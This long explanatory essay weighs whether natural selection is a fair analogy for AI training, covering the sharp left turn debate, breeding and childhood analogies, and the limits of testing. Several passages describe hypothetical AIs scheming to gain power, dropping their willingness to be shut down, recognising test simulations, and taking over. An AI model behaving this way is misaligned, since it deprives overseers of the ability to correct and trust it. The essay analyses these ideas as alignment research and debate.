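A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* separates three claims that people in this dispute often confuse. The first is that a process that selects for some result need not produce a mind that wants it. As evidence, the commenter notes that people who know that donating sperm or eggs would spread their genes often still don't donate. Cannell disputes even this modest claim, replying that people do explicitly want reproductive success, to varying degrees, and that an ancient Sumerian who lived for his descendants and kin was pursuing it. That wish is close to wanting fitness, but a person can have it and still turn down an easy way to leave more descendants, which is enough to support the first claim. The second, much stronger claim is that such a process can never produce a mind that wants the result. That is probably false even for evolution, since among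 billions of people there is very likely somebody who understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximise it. The third claim is about how often the mismatch would be disastrous, and the commenter declines to give a probability without knowing the details of the process.

Biology doesn't show how likely a mismatch is between what selection favours and what a mind wants. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and a defender in the discussion asks why that should matter. It matters little for minds, because bacteria and trees have no plans that could depart from their fitness. That leaves humans as the only species that can understand what selection favoured and decide to do something else. One species is enough to show that a mismatch can happen, but far too few to estimate how often it would.

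The human case also shows that some drives survive new conditions much better than others. An artificial sweetener with almost no food value can satisfy a liking for sweetness. Parental love has lasted through farming, cities and the contraceptive pill, and most people who feel it would reject a convincing doll because they want a real child who does well. Even this drive doesn't match genetic relatedness exactly, since adoptive parents feel it too. Selection for passing on genes produced minds that care about things that used to accompany success at it, and some of those things still accompany it much more reliably than others.

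## How closely does training an AI resemble natural selection?

Natural selection and gradient descent both build complicated systems through many small changes, most of which slightly improve a score. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two are similar enough for evolution to serve as a warning that a trained AI may want something other than what training selected for. Many critics accept that evolution produced this mismatch in humans but doubt that it tells us much about AI, because training differs from evolution in ways that should help developers.

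| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | The weights in one network |
| What gets scored | Organisms, by the copies of their genes they leave | Outputs, by prediction error and later by reward |
| Where changes come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | A calculation of how each weight affects the score |
| How long one step takes | A generation | Often seconds |
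| Who sets the conditions | Nobody | Mostly the developers |

### One step of each

Take a network with a single weight $w$, and suppose its error is $(w-3)^2$, so that the best value is 3. Training starts at $w = 0$, where the error is 9. The slope of the error is $2(w-3)$, which is −6 at that point, so raising the weight will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0 - 0.1 \times (-6) = 0.6$$

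and the error falls to 5.76. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after ten steps the weight is about 2.68.

Breeders have a formula of their own for one generation of selection:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$, the selection differential, is how far the average of the chosen parents differs from the average of the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is roughly the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on through their genes, and $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose the maize in a field averages 200 cm, and a breeder saves seed only from plants that average 210 cm and pollinated one another. If the heritability is 0.3, the next crop will be $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ cm taller on average. The other 7 cm came from things like better soil, which the seeds don't inherit. The formula works equally well if a flood, rather than a breeder,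 eliminates the shorter plants.

One round of breeding for taller plants and one step of gradient descent both make modest progress. The breeder never learns which genes made the plants taller and has to wait for useful mutations to appear. But gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, even when there are a trillion weights, and adjusts each one accordingly.

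Like evolution, gradient descent can't jump to a distant design, even a better one. Carlsmith points out that it responds only to the effects of tiny adjustments. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and doubts that any tiny change to the connections in the man's brain would make him devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't fully trust this intuition, since people once found it just as obvious that eyes couldn't evolve by small steps, and a network with billions of weights can be adjusted in a huge number of ways.

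The route evolution takes clearly affects where it ends up, and may be part of the reason no animal has wheels. The evidence for neural networks is mixed. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent sometimes gives much the same result as drawing networks at random until one scores well enough, in which case the route would hardly matter. Carlsmith guesses that it does matter.

### How much can one step teach?

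A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one chick in eight survives to breed, its survival provides at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits about which genes are good. A sexually reproducing population can gain more information, because mixing genes lets selection act on many of them at once. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, the information such a population gains per generation grows with the square root of the number of genes. With a million genes, it gains roughly a thousand bits per generation.

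Pretraining supplies far more information. The model that gave "Paris" a probability of 20 percent received $\log_2(1/0.2)$, or about 2.3 bits, from the right answer. Developers often average the slopes from millions of such predictions before each training step. Four million predictions at two bits each could supply up to eight million bits, although the model won't retain all of them.

Reinforcement learning is much closer to natural selection in this respect. If an automatic check reports only whether a program passed its tests, the model gets at most one bit of information for work that may have taken hours. Training then makes everything the model did in a successful attempt a little more likely, including steps that contributed nothing. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it lies next to a useful one on the chromosome. Over many attempts,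 the reinforcement of most useless steps cancels out, but a habit that nearly always accompanies success will stay. Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals to come mainly from training on long, difficult tasks, so their analogy fits best at the stage they worry about most.

### Who sets the conditions?

Developers choose an AI's training text, its tasks and how to score it, whereas nobody arranged the droughts and predators that shaped our ancestors. The developers' control is incomplete, since nobody has read the trillions of words used in pretraining. Competition between companies also affects which models survive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this competition is a form of natural selection and will favour AIs that are good at gaining influence.

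*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, addresses the worry that natural selection produces selfishness and power-seeking, because it is ruthlessly competitive and cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. The paper compares AI development to domestication instead, because people decide which traits to keep and may well keep obedience, even in a fiercely competitive market. It accepts that AIs that escaped and copied themselves without supervision would undergo ordinary natural selection, and that this could be very dangerous. But an AI would have to escape first, so natural selection among AIs can't explain why the first one misbehaved.

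### A genome that builds a brain

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes the best-known objection to the analogy. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a rapid growth in an AI's abilities after which it is no longer aligned.) Pope compares evolution with the learning that happens within a single generation of animals. Animals learn throughout their lives, and most of what they learned is lost when they die. Selection then slightly alters the genes that will build the next generation's brains.

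Evolution shaped a genome, the genome builds a brain, and the brain does the learning, whereas gradient descent works directly on the network that does the thinking. Pope compares the genome to the code that sets up a training run, and the pattern of connections in a brain to the network's weights. The human genome has about 3.1 billion DNA letters, each holding two bits, which comes to less than a gigabyte. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, more than 10,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes therefore can't specify those connections one by one, but they can supply a way of learning and some built-in rewards, such as pleasure at the taste of fat and sugar.

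Pope thinks this changes the meaning of examples such as ice cream. People like ice cream because they ate some, it set off their built-in rewards, and they learned to want more. Evolution produced a way of learning, which each new brain uses to learn from its modern surroundings, so no single mind was trained in the Stone Age and then moved to the modern world. Two brains that learn from different experiences will usually differ more than one trained brain does when it meets something new, so he thinks the analogy makes AIs look less predictable than they are. He advises developers not to reward AIs for bad actions, but admits that this is harder than it sounds because they often use reward models whose exact workings they don't know.

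He is right about the structure, so we can't treat the whole of human evolution as one long training run. But people sometimes change their behaviour in conditions they didn't grow up in. Women who were adults before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 took it because it gave them something they already wanted. The advice about rewards also works only when somebody can recognise a bad action. The chatbot learned to please its raters even though they never rewarded anything that looked bad to them.

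Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the small size of the genome. He argues that selection had to fit its results into little information, which favoured simple solutions, so he expects gradient descent to produce something stranger. Pope replies that gradient descent already has a strong bias toward simple solutions. He wouldn't know which of two identical networks would turn out simpler if one were trained by gradient descent and the other by simulated evolution. Experiments on networks could settle this much better than the size of the human genome can.

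Pope adds that selection could never favour ancestors who cared about genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. He compares this to directing a plane to a particular airport when you can only change the shape of its fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, forms a fairly good concept of what people value long before developers finish training it. This seems to be his most important point, because training could attach the model's motives to a concept it already has.

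### Selection on people who understand fitness

Understanding genetic fitness hasn't made people pursue it, but Hamilton published his rule only in 1964, so selection has had very few generations to act on people who know about it. Carlsmith considers what would happen if selection kept acting on such people.

Natural selection might adjust the desires people already have, for example by strengthening the craving for a baby or making contraceptives seem disgusting. It might also produce people who want to spread their genes for its own sake. Others might care about something else, such as the distant future of their religion, and raise twelve children because the religion will need members. As long as large families served that aim, these believers would leave as many descendants as people who loved children. But if recruiting strangers became easier than raising children, they might stop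 having them.

The believer corresponds to one of Carlsmith's schemers, which behave well in order to gain power. A squirrel can't be a schemer, because it doesn't know what selection favours. Pope is therefore right that an AI that understands its developers' wishes could come to share them, whereas no Stone Age human could have come to care about genetic fitness. But an AI with that understanding could also satisfy its developers for other reasons. Small steps probably favour adjusting existing desires, at least at first, but this is an unconfirmed guess about brains and networks.

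### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill says he thinks evolution is a fine way to introduce newcomers to AI training and to show that a system may not behave as trained in unfamiliar conditions, but a bad guide to how difficult alignment will be. His main reason is that nothing in evolution aimed at producing creatures that would keep maximising their fitness in strange surroundings, whereas developers want their AIs to behave well in new situations and can work toward that.

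He adds four more specific advantages that developers have over natural selection. They can test an AI in many different situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail as it trains, whereas natural selection acted only on randomly varying genomes. They have tools that give a limited view of how a network works internally. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution often favoured.

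These advantages differ considerably in strength. Wanting good behaviour in new situations prompts people to look for ways to get it, as the researchers did when they moved the coin in the video game, but it doesn't provide a method. Looking inside networks may become more useful than it is now. Developers can shape a mind in detail, though less so in reinforcement learning, where a long attempt may receive a single score. Training against a desire for power looks especially valuable, because evolution favoured that desire for so long. It would work less well if developers also rewarded success at tasks in which acquiring money or access helps.

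Testing is probably developers' greatest advantage over evolution in dealing with ordinary faults, since they can find a fault, correct it and test again. But testing can't easily cover problems that appear only in more capable systems. MIRI's staff accept that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but expect those tools to be inadequate in a race to build superintelligence, because they think developers mostly patch the misbehaviour they notice without finding its cause.

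### What was the analogy meant to prove?

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill's list targets an argument the book doesn't make. He reads the chapter on training as using evolution and several examples from AI to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. In his view, this implies only that alignment is difficult enough that fools shouldn't attempt it.

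Gillen says the book's stronger conclusion depends on further premises: that some of the complications are hard to detect, some are hard to correct, and some may appear only after an AI has done a lot of thinking and learning, revised itself, or built other AIs. MacAskill left these premises out, so he seemed to be refuting an argument that went straight from contraception to human extinction. Gillen also thinks the list compared evolution with the wrong thing. He takes the book to be talking about a single run of gradient descent on a fixed training set, without human intervention. The tests and inspections that people carry out on an AI are separate from that run.

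Other researchers weren't persuaded. One answered that the popular book never draws this distinction, so hardly any reader would find it there. This researcher added that if Yudkowsky and Soares meant training in that narrow sense, they needed to explain what happens when developers examine the results and make changes, as companies do. Another pointed out that nobody is offering a proof, and argued that if MacAskill thinks the supporting premises fail, he can fairly say that the book rests mainly on evolution and that evolution isn't enough. Gillen replied that a general reader can work out the rest, because anyone who accepts that strange goals are hard to detect, and that corrections often fail to carry over to new situations, can see why examining the results might not help.

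Gillen's account is probably the better statement of the argument, but evolution can support much less of it. Nobody was there to inspect our ancestors' motives or correct them, so human history can't show whether doing so would have worked. The premises about detection and correction therefore need evidence from AI. Some of MacAskill's points also apply to a single training run, because developers choose the training situations before it starts and gradient descent shapes the network in detail during it.

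Direct evidence shows that even a single training run can have unpredictable results. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same examples for every copy, but varied the order of the examples and the random starting values in the final layer. The copies all scored about 84 percent on ordinary test questions. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from zero to 66 percent. This supports Gillen's modest claim better than the squirrel or peacock examples do. It also shows how testing helps, since the researchers found the difference by testing the copies on the right kind of question.

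### Dogs, foxes and hens

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AIs on human ratings, thinks animal breeding would be a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection a "relatively weak analogy", mainly because people can shape AI training deliberately. If somebody bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he would expect them to have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might not fail until the people being bred had abilities far beyond ours. In the same essay, he still gives powerful AIs a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity.

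A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong compares training an AI to breeding dogs. Over thousands of years, dogs have become much more comfortable with people than wolves are, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The post argues that people bred dogs to behave well in particular settings, so it is irrelevant that dogs don't maximise their genetic fitness everywhere. Gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because it doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation and can give a network concepts that no breeder could put into a dog's genes.

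Breeding can change temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, letting only the tamest few reproduce. By the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the share of such pups had grown from 18 percent in the tenth generation to between 70 and 80 percent. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears and white patches, which nobody had selected for, although Belyaev's original farmed foxes may already have carried some of these traits.

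An experiment with hens shows that the traits a breeder gets depend on what the breeder measures. A hen can lay more eggs than her cage mates by bullying them, so choosing the best individual layers may also mean choosing bullies. In the 1980s William Muir, of Purdue University, began housing hens in family groups, counting eggs by cage, and breeding from the groups that did best. The birds became calmer, and yearly deaths fell from 68 percent in the second generation to about 9 percent in the third. Over the same few generations, yearly production rose from 91 eggs per hen to 237. An AI developer can likewise change the score used in training when it turns out to reward the wrong thing, provided that someone notices the problem.

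A member of MIRI's staff objects that breeders start from a known animal. A wolf already lives in a group and pays attention to its companions, and its puppies vary within fairly narrow limits. A new neural network has no such background, so it may change in ways that nobody thought to watch for. The staff member compares this to the tiger, which is bright orange because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Tigers that deer could spot went hungry, but the deer's eyesight didn't limit how conspicuous tigers could look to an animal with better colour vision. Developers may likewise be unable to see some of the traits that training produces.

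This is a fair reason to doubt that AIs will be as predictable as puppies. But developers begin the later stages of training with a pretrained model, which has learned a great deal about people from their writing. They can also give it billions of examples of what they want, and train abilities, such as speaking English, that nobody could breed into a dog. On the other hand, the model's familiar language may hide unfamiliar ways of thinking, and we know far less about how it works than about wolves.

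The comparison with dog breeding is also incomplete, because people have never had to trust dogs with more power than their owners have. The LessWrong post describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that still love company and walks, but replace us with better owners that they design themselves. A breeder who had seen only ordinary dogs would have no evidence about whether superintelligent ones would do this.

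### Growing up

Pope prefers to compare AI training with the learning a person does over a lifetime. A child's brain learns partly by predicting what it will see and hear, and partly from rewards, which is roughly how developers train a language model. Most children grow into adults who care about other people, even though their parents make plenty of mistakes and can't inspect their brains. If this fairly crude process usually produces decent people, perhaps a similar one could produce decent AIs.

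Alex Turner, who developed this view alongside Pope, argues that the concept of honesty or of one's family forms through experience, in a slightly different place in each brain. A genome therefore can't contain an instruction to care about whatever that part of the brain represents. It has to rely on simple built-in rewards and learning instead. On this view, human kindness is an example of complicated values growing out of a simple reward system.

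The usual reply is that innate traits matter more than this suggests, because a human upbringing produces a human adult only when the baby is human. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son Donald. Over nine months Gua learned to use a spoon and to respond to many spoken requests, but she never said a word, while Donald began to imitate her barks for food.

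Differences between children also suggest that inherited temperament matters. Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' reports to compare identical and fraternal twins aged seven. They estimated in 2005 that genetic differences accounted for about two-thirds of what set apart children with extreme levels of callous traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others. This shows that ordinary homes don't reliably make every child kind, but the estimate describes differences within one population, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of kindness is innate.

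Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, thinks human social instincts depend on specific innate reward signals that nobody yet understands well enough to build into a machine. If so, an AI might learn in much the same way as a child and still end up without a child's concern for others. The forum post about dogs gives a reason for hope. People's innate rewards sometimes encourage cruelty, since humiliating a rival can feel good, and parents can't switch those rewards off, but developers can choose which rewards to give an AI.

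Pretraining complicates the comparison further, because a model learns from millions of accounts of people keeping promises and comforting one another, while a baby starts life without having read any. A model might acquire something like human motives by learning to continue those accounts, or it might learn to describe the motives accurately without having them. We can't tell which from Gua or the twins, because they had no such training.

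Learning within a lifetime also supports one of Yudkowsky and Soares's points, that training can improve a learner's score without making the learner care about the score. Pope observes that the brain constantly trains itself to predict what the eyes will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. He uses this to argue that a system trained to predict text needn't want predictable text, and he is probably right.

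### Which conclusions survive?

The claim that a training score needn't become the trained system's goal doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. Childhood learning and the coin game are also examples of it, even though all three make their changes in very different ways. Showing that gradient descent is unlike natural selection therefore removes only one example.

Any estimate of how far an AI's goals will depart from what its developers intended is much harder to defend. Human beings ended up a long way from maximising fitness, but for nearly all of their history no ancestor had the concept of fitness, nobody tested them in advance, and nobody corrected the result. Developers can give a language model the concept of what they intend, test the model in advance, and correct it. The human case therefore probably exaggerates how badly an AI will turn out in situations that developers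 can set up and judge. The human case doesn't justify the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The comparison with evolution fits better where those advantages fail, such as when graders can't judge an answer properly. Developers also can't learn from scoring, however careful, what an AI would do in a situation that can't arise during training, such as one in which it really could overpower everyone. How worried to be then depends on how many such situations a superintelligence would meet, and on whether good behaviour in other situations would carry over to them.

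## Would an AI's goals stay the same as its abilities grew?

An observer who watched people 50,000 years ago might have thought that they wanted to pass on their genes. It was hard then to satisfy a desire for food or sex without also improving one's reproductive fitness. The difference between these desires and a desire to pass on genes became clear only once people had sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares also infer from this that even if a weak AI reliably does what its developers want, it may stop once it is capable enough to have new options.

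In machine learning, "distribution shift" is a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it later operates in. The cause is usually outside the system, as when a self-driving car trained in California has to drive in snow. People caused their own distribution shift by inventing things, and a very capable AI could do the same.

### The sharp left turn, step by step

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that works well far outside its training, and that it will master physics, bioengineering and psychology to the point of threatening the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thinks it probably won't need special training for its greatest feats, since humans reached the Moon without evolving over generations to be better rocket engineers. Soares expects the AI's alignment to fail as its abilities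 rapidly increase, and he calls this combination a "sharp left turn".

Soares expects abilities to carry over to new situations because errors lead to failure. An AI that overestimates the strength of steel will design a bridge that collapses, whatever it wanted the bridge for. Many of the same bad habits of thought also lead to failure in chess, chemistry and programming, so training on very different tasks pushes a system toward the same accurate ways of thinking. He compares these ways of thinking to a well that systems slide into, but the well has a "free parameter", which is what the AI uses its thinking for. An AI that wants red barns and an AI that wants its owner's approval can both benefit from learning how paint dries, but nothing they learn about paint will show either that its goal is wrong.

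Soares also thinks that as an AI got better at thinking, it would lose some of what its developers had taught it. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining Minecraft. The AI also answers moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. When the AI's abilities then leap, it keeps what it learned about not fooling itself, because that helps with everything, but it loses its willingness to be shut down, because an AI pursuing almost any outcome can do more to bring it about while running.

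The contrast between abilities and goals is somewhat less sharp than this. Developers correct an AI's goals whenever they penalise bad behaviour, though they can penalise only what they notice. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment should generalise further than abilities, partly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, a language model learns what people think of theft long before it could run a bank.

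An AI's knowledge of human wishes wouldn't reassure Soares. He says that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to give up its hunger and eat only to increase its evolutionary fitness. He and Millidge disagree about whether training ties an AI's motives to what it knows about human wishes. If it does, the motives could improve along with the knowledge.

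### Why did human abilities leap?

People often tell Soares that no single AI could pull so far ahead, because some government or large company would already have one nearly as good. He replies that in the only example available, natural selection worked continuously and still produced a species that broke sharply with earlier trends. With machines, humans now travel much faster and higher than other animals and carry much more weight.

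Pope thinks that a known mechanism explains this leap and that AI training lacks it. Human culture saved some of the learning that other species lose with each death. To estimate how much difference this made, he supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about

$$2 \times 20 \times 365 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

adjustments, against one step of natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than the genes do. The figure assumes that one adjustment in a brain achieves about as much as one generation of selection, and Pope suspects that it achieves more.

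On this account, individual brains improved gradually, and the leap came when learning began to accumulate across generations. Before that, nearly all learning was lost when the individual died. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large network and keep the result, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate.

Pope says that developers who wanted to repeat the human leap in ability would have to do three strange things: build a learner whose rewards don't refer to what the developers want, give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers may have problems with fire, but they can't learn about those problems from this company's record.

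Pope does think AI might advance very fast in other ways, if AIs help with AI research or gather their own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working in the first case. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in ability, and expected none of the advances to make any of the methods fail. He thinks AIs that choose their own data are riskier, because repeated rounds of this could leave them with strange values.

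### How well do we understand culture?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Pope's account of evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on plenty of what they learn. Young monkeys imitate adults, and about a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. Kulveit wonders why such a large gain would still have been available to humans if keeping a parent's knowledge was so valuable and evolution had already produced the means to copy it.

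He suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and changed from brain to brain and produced advantages such as fire, language and trade. He imagines a world in which anyone who recites a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by half. People there might have been well able to pass on knowledge for ages, but advanced suddenly only when they found the string. The modern child's great capacity for learning also doesn't show what started the process, since thousands of generations of living with culture may have produced that capacity.

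One reader of Kulveit's reply answered that beavers inherit their parents' dams but don't build better ones each generation. Pope's argument depends only on animals not improving on what they inherit, and the evidence on chimpanzees mostly supports that. Kulveit's point is still good, because nobody knows why humans began to improve on what they inherited. His reply makes a sudden leap in AI harder to rule out but doesn't show that one is likely.

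Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the title's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If humans had taken millions of years to build a civilisation, improving steadily, and had consciously pursued their genetic fitness throughout, everybody would have found that reassuring about AI. So what actually happened should count as some evidence on the other side. Pope replied that it counts only if we would have been surprised to see the leap without some general tendency for growing minds to leap. In symbols, let $G$ be that general tendency and $L$ the human leap. Then

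$$\frac{P(G \mid L)}{P(\text{not } G \mid L)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(L \mid G)}{P(L \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone gives $G$ a 50 percent probability and thinks it would make the human leap certain. The fact that the leap happened then raises the probability of $G$ to only 53 percent if culture alone had a 90 percent chance of producing it, but to 83 percent if culture alone had a 20 percent chance. Pope puts the figure for culture near 100 percent. Kulveit's doubts are a reason to put it lower, so evolution provides some evidence for $G$, though how much depends on a question about prehistory that nobody can answer at present.

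Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's own argument allows for a leap like the one humans made. He compares AIs that do AI research to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that gather data for their successors to parents who pass on culture. Even if AIs took over the research one job at a time, progress that used to take decades might take a few years and then months, which seems to him "a sharp enough left turn". Pope answers that fast progress is a sharp left turn only if alignment fails at the same time.

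### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he draws a useful one from a made-up story about evolution in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). In the story, a designer called Ev wants people to have as many descendants as possible. Ev gives the human brain a way of learning and a set of innate drives, then leaves. People keep learning and inventing, and they use their inventions to satisfy the drives in ways Ev never intended.

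Two common objections to the evolution analogy don't apply here. Ev, unlike evolution, was trying to make something. And the trouble comes from a learner that continues by itself after the person who set its rewards has stopped watching, not from learning that was going to waste. The same could happen to an AI company.

Byrnes had made a related point in a comment on Pope's essay. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved this way and passed the best human players within days. The language models of 2023 couldn't do this. Byrnes thought that if somebody found a method that worked for general systems, their abilities might rise very quickly. Another commenter saw no reason to expect one big discovery,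 because companies might first find a weak version and improve it gradually.

The story also suggests supervision as a remedy. If Ev had stayed, Ev could have taken the first contraceptive as a warning and changed people's drives before many of them used it. Byrnes thinks people disagree about whether goals or abilities carry over better partly because they make different assumptions about how much supervision AIs will have. He is mostly pessimistic, because supervision costs money and slows an AI down, which will give companies reasons to reduce it as their systems become more useful.

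### Long reasoning and AI-led research

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some readers have asked whether this recreates the arrangement Pope called absurd. A model may try dozens of approaches to a hard problem and learn from its failures, while training scores only the final answer. This looks a little like evolution, in which an animal learns all its life but selection depends on whether it leaves offspring.

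Training an AI differs from evolution in important ways. Natural selection can't encode an animal's experiences in its genes, but gradient descent can adjust a model's weights in response to every word of its reasoning. The model also begins each problem with the same weights, which already contain a good deal of information about what people value. And developers can read the reasoning, at least while models still reason in ordinary language. Training may eventually favour a more compact form of reasoning that people can't follow, and developers would then lose much of this advantage.

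Reasoning models support the first half of Soares's argument. Pope points out that a system can keep improving on its own work only if something can distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. The rules do this in chess, and a proof checker does it in mathematics, where AI has lately advanced fastest. No comparable checker exists for military strategy or most scientific theories, so Pope expects less from self-improvement there. No one has a checker for good goals either. A model that trains for months against a proof checker will get much better at proofs, but that training will never penalize it for having the wrong goals.

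AI-led research has also become a practical concern. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it announced that it would make the model less effective for some uses without telling users. It justified this partly by the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AIs repeatedly build better AIs, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison believed these were the first silent restrictions the company had announced, and thought the justification still sounded like science fiction.

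None of this refutes Pope, who in 2023 named AI research by AIs as a possible cause of rapid growth. But this possibility makes his 88 pairs more important than his account of culture. The advances on his list came from human researchers and left models at broadly similar levels of ability. Mowshowitz agrees that it is good news when alignment methods survive such advances, but he expects the methods to fail as models become more capable, which those cases hardly test. Pope suggested picking an alignment method and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance damages the method. Laboratories can and should do this with every new advance, though they will have less time for it if AIs produce advances faster than people can check them.

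### Reflection, successors and new options

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to keep changing after its developers finish building it. One cause is reflection. People who notice that they are lazy or jealous sometimes try to change, and an AI that could edit itself might change much more thoroughly. It wouldn't necessarily fix bad goals, because, as Häggström argued, it would judge them by the goals it already had. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) adds that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't mind lacking that concern.

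Reflection could also make a fairly good AI worse. If training left an AI with some concern for people but a stronger dislike of contradictions in its own motives, it might remove the concern to become consistent. But reflection could also preserve alignment, because an AI that clearly cared about people would see that losing this concern would be bad for them and would try to keep it. So reflection is most dangerous in an AI whose goals are still inconsistent, and we can't predict which of its motives would prevail.

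Successors are another cause of change. An AI that builds a more capable AI has its own alignment problem, because its successor may not share its goals. Small risks add up over many generations. If each new version has an independent probability $p$ of losing the original goal, the chance that the goal survives $n$ versions is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, a goal has a 37 percent chance of lasting through a thousand versions. In the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for something like a mathematical proof that an AI could use to trust its successors, so that each change wouldn't bring a new risk of disaster. Nobody has such a method for neural networks.

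In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) sees some hope in this. A more capable AI with different goals would threaten the AI that built it, much as it would threaten people, so an AI that understood the danger might refuse to build one. He grants that AIs could still hack, deceive people or control weapons without improving themselves. An AI might also build successors despite the risk, as human companies do now, if it expected rivals to do so first.

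New options could change what an AI does even if its goals stayed the same, as sucralose changed what people eat. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder thinks we could foresee many of the resulting failures. In a comment on Hanson (2025), *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he argues that any mind with limited resources will need quick ways to detect that it has got something useful, and that these detectors will check only a few features. We should therefore expect new things with the same features, such as sweeteners, to trigger the detectors without being useful. Another commenter replied that this explanation works for ice cream but not for poetry, monasteries or chess. Developers could use Lieder's idea to look for likely failures, but it probably won't find them all.

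### The test that nobody can run

The most important new option an AI might gain as its abilities grow is taking control from people and keeping it. Its developers would want to know beforehand whether it would do so.

Developers can't safely test whether an AI would take over by giving it a real chance to do so. They can build a simulation in which a takeover appears possible, but the AI may realise that it is in a simulation and behave well for that reason. If it doesn't realise, the developers learn how an AI behaves when people can still fool it, and they may not be able to fool the next one. Running many tests doesn't solve this. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, its developers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in a thousand trials of that kind. They have learned much less about how it would behave when a takeover is really possible,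 because that wasn't the case in any of the trials.

In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions beforehand. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Adler points out that rocket engineers at least understand their machines in detail and can pay for another attempt.

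This argument shows that evidence from testing has to be indirect, and that developers would be in a much better position if they could read a system's goals from its weights. It doesn't show that the AI would attempt a takeover. An honest person who has never had the chance to steal a fortune may well turn down the first chance they get.

### Could people learn from each generation?

Many critics reply that companies will build a series of AIs, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can study each one before building the next, so nobody will have to jump from a harmless chatbot to a superintelligence. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes a path like this, where people control each AI's goals and abilities well enough to use it for work on making later systems safe. Even an AI with bad goals could be useful if it had no realistic way to act on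 them. Kraus writes in Lawfare that Yudkowsky and Soares leave questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

Soares expects the earlier generations to mislead people, as OpenMind's games did. He admits that sceptics of his view will probably remain sceptical until it is too late, which makes the view hard to test. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind if it contradicted his model. Seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability with no sharp left turn could also change it, but he couldn't say where those thresholds were. Because he gives so little guidance about what would count against his forecast, it deserves less confidence than he places in it.

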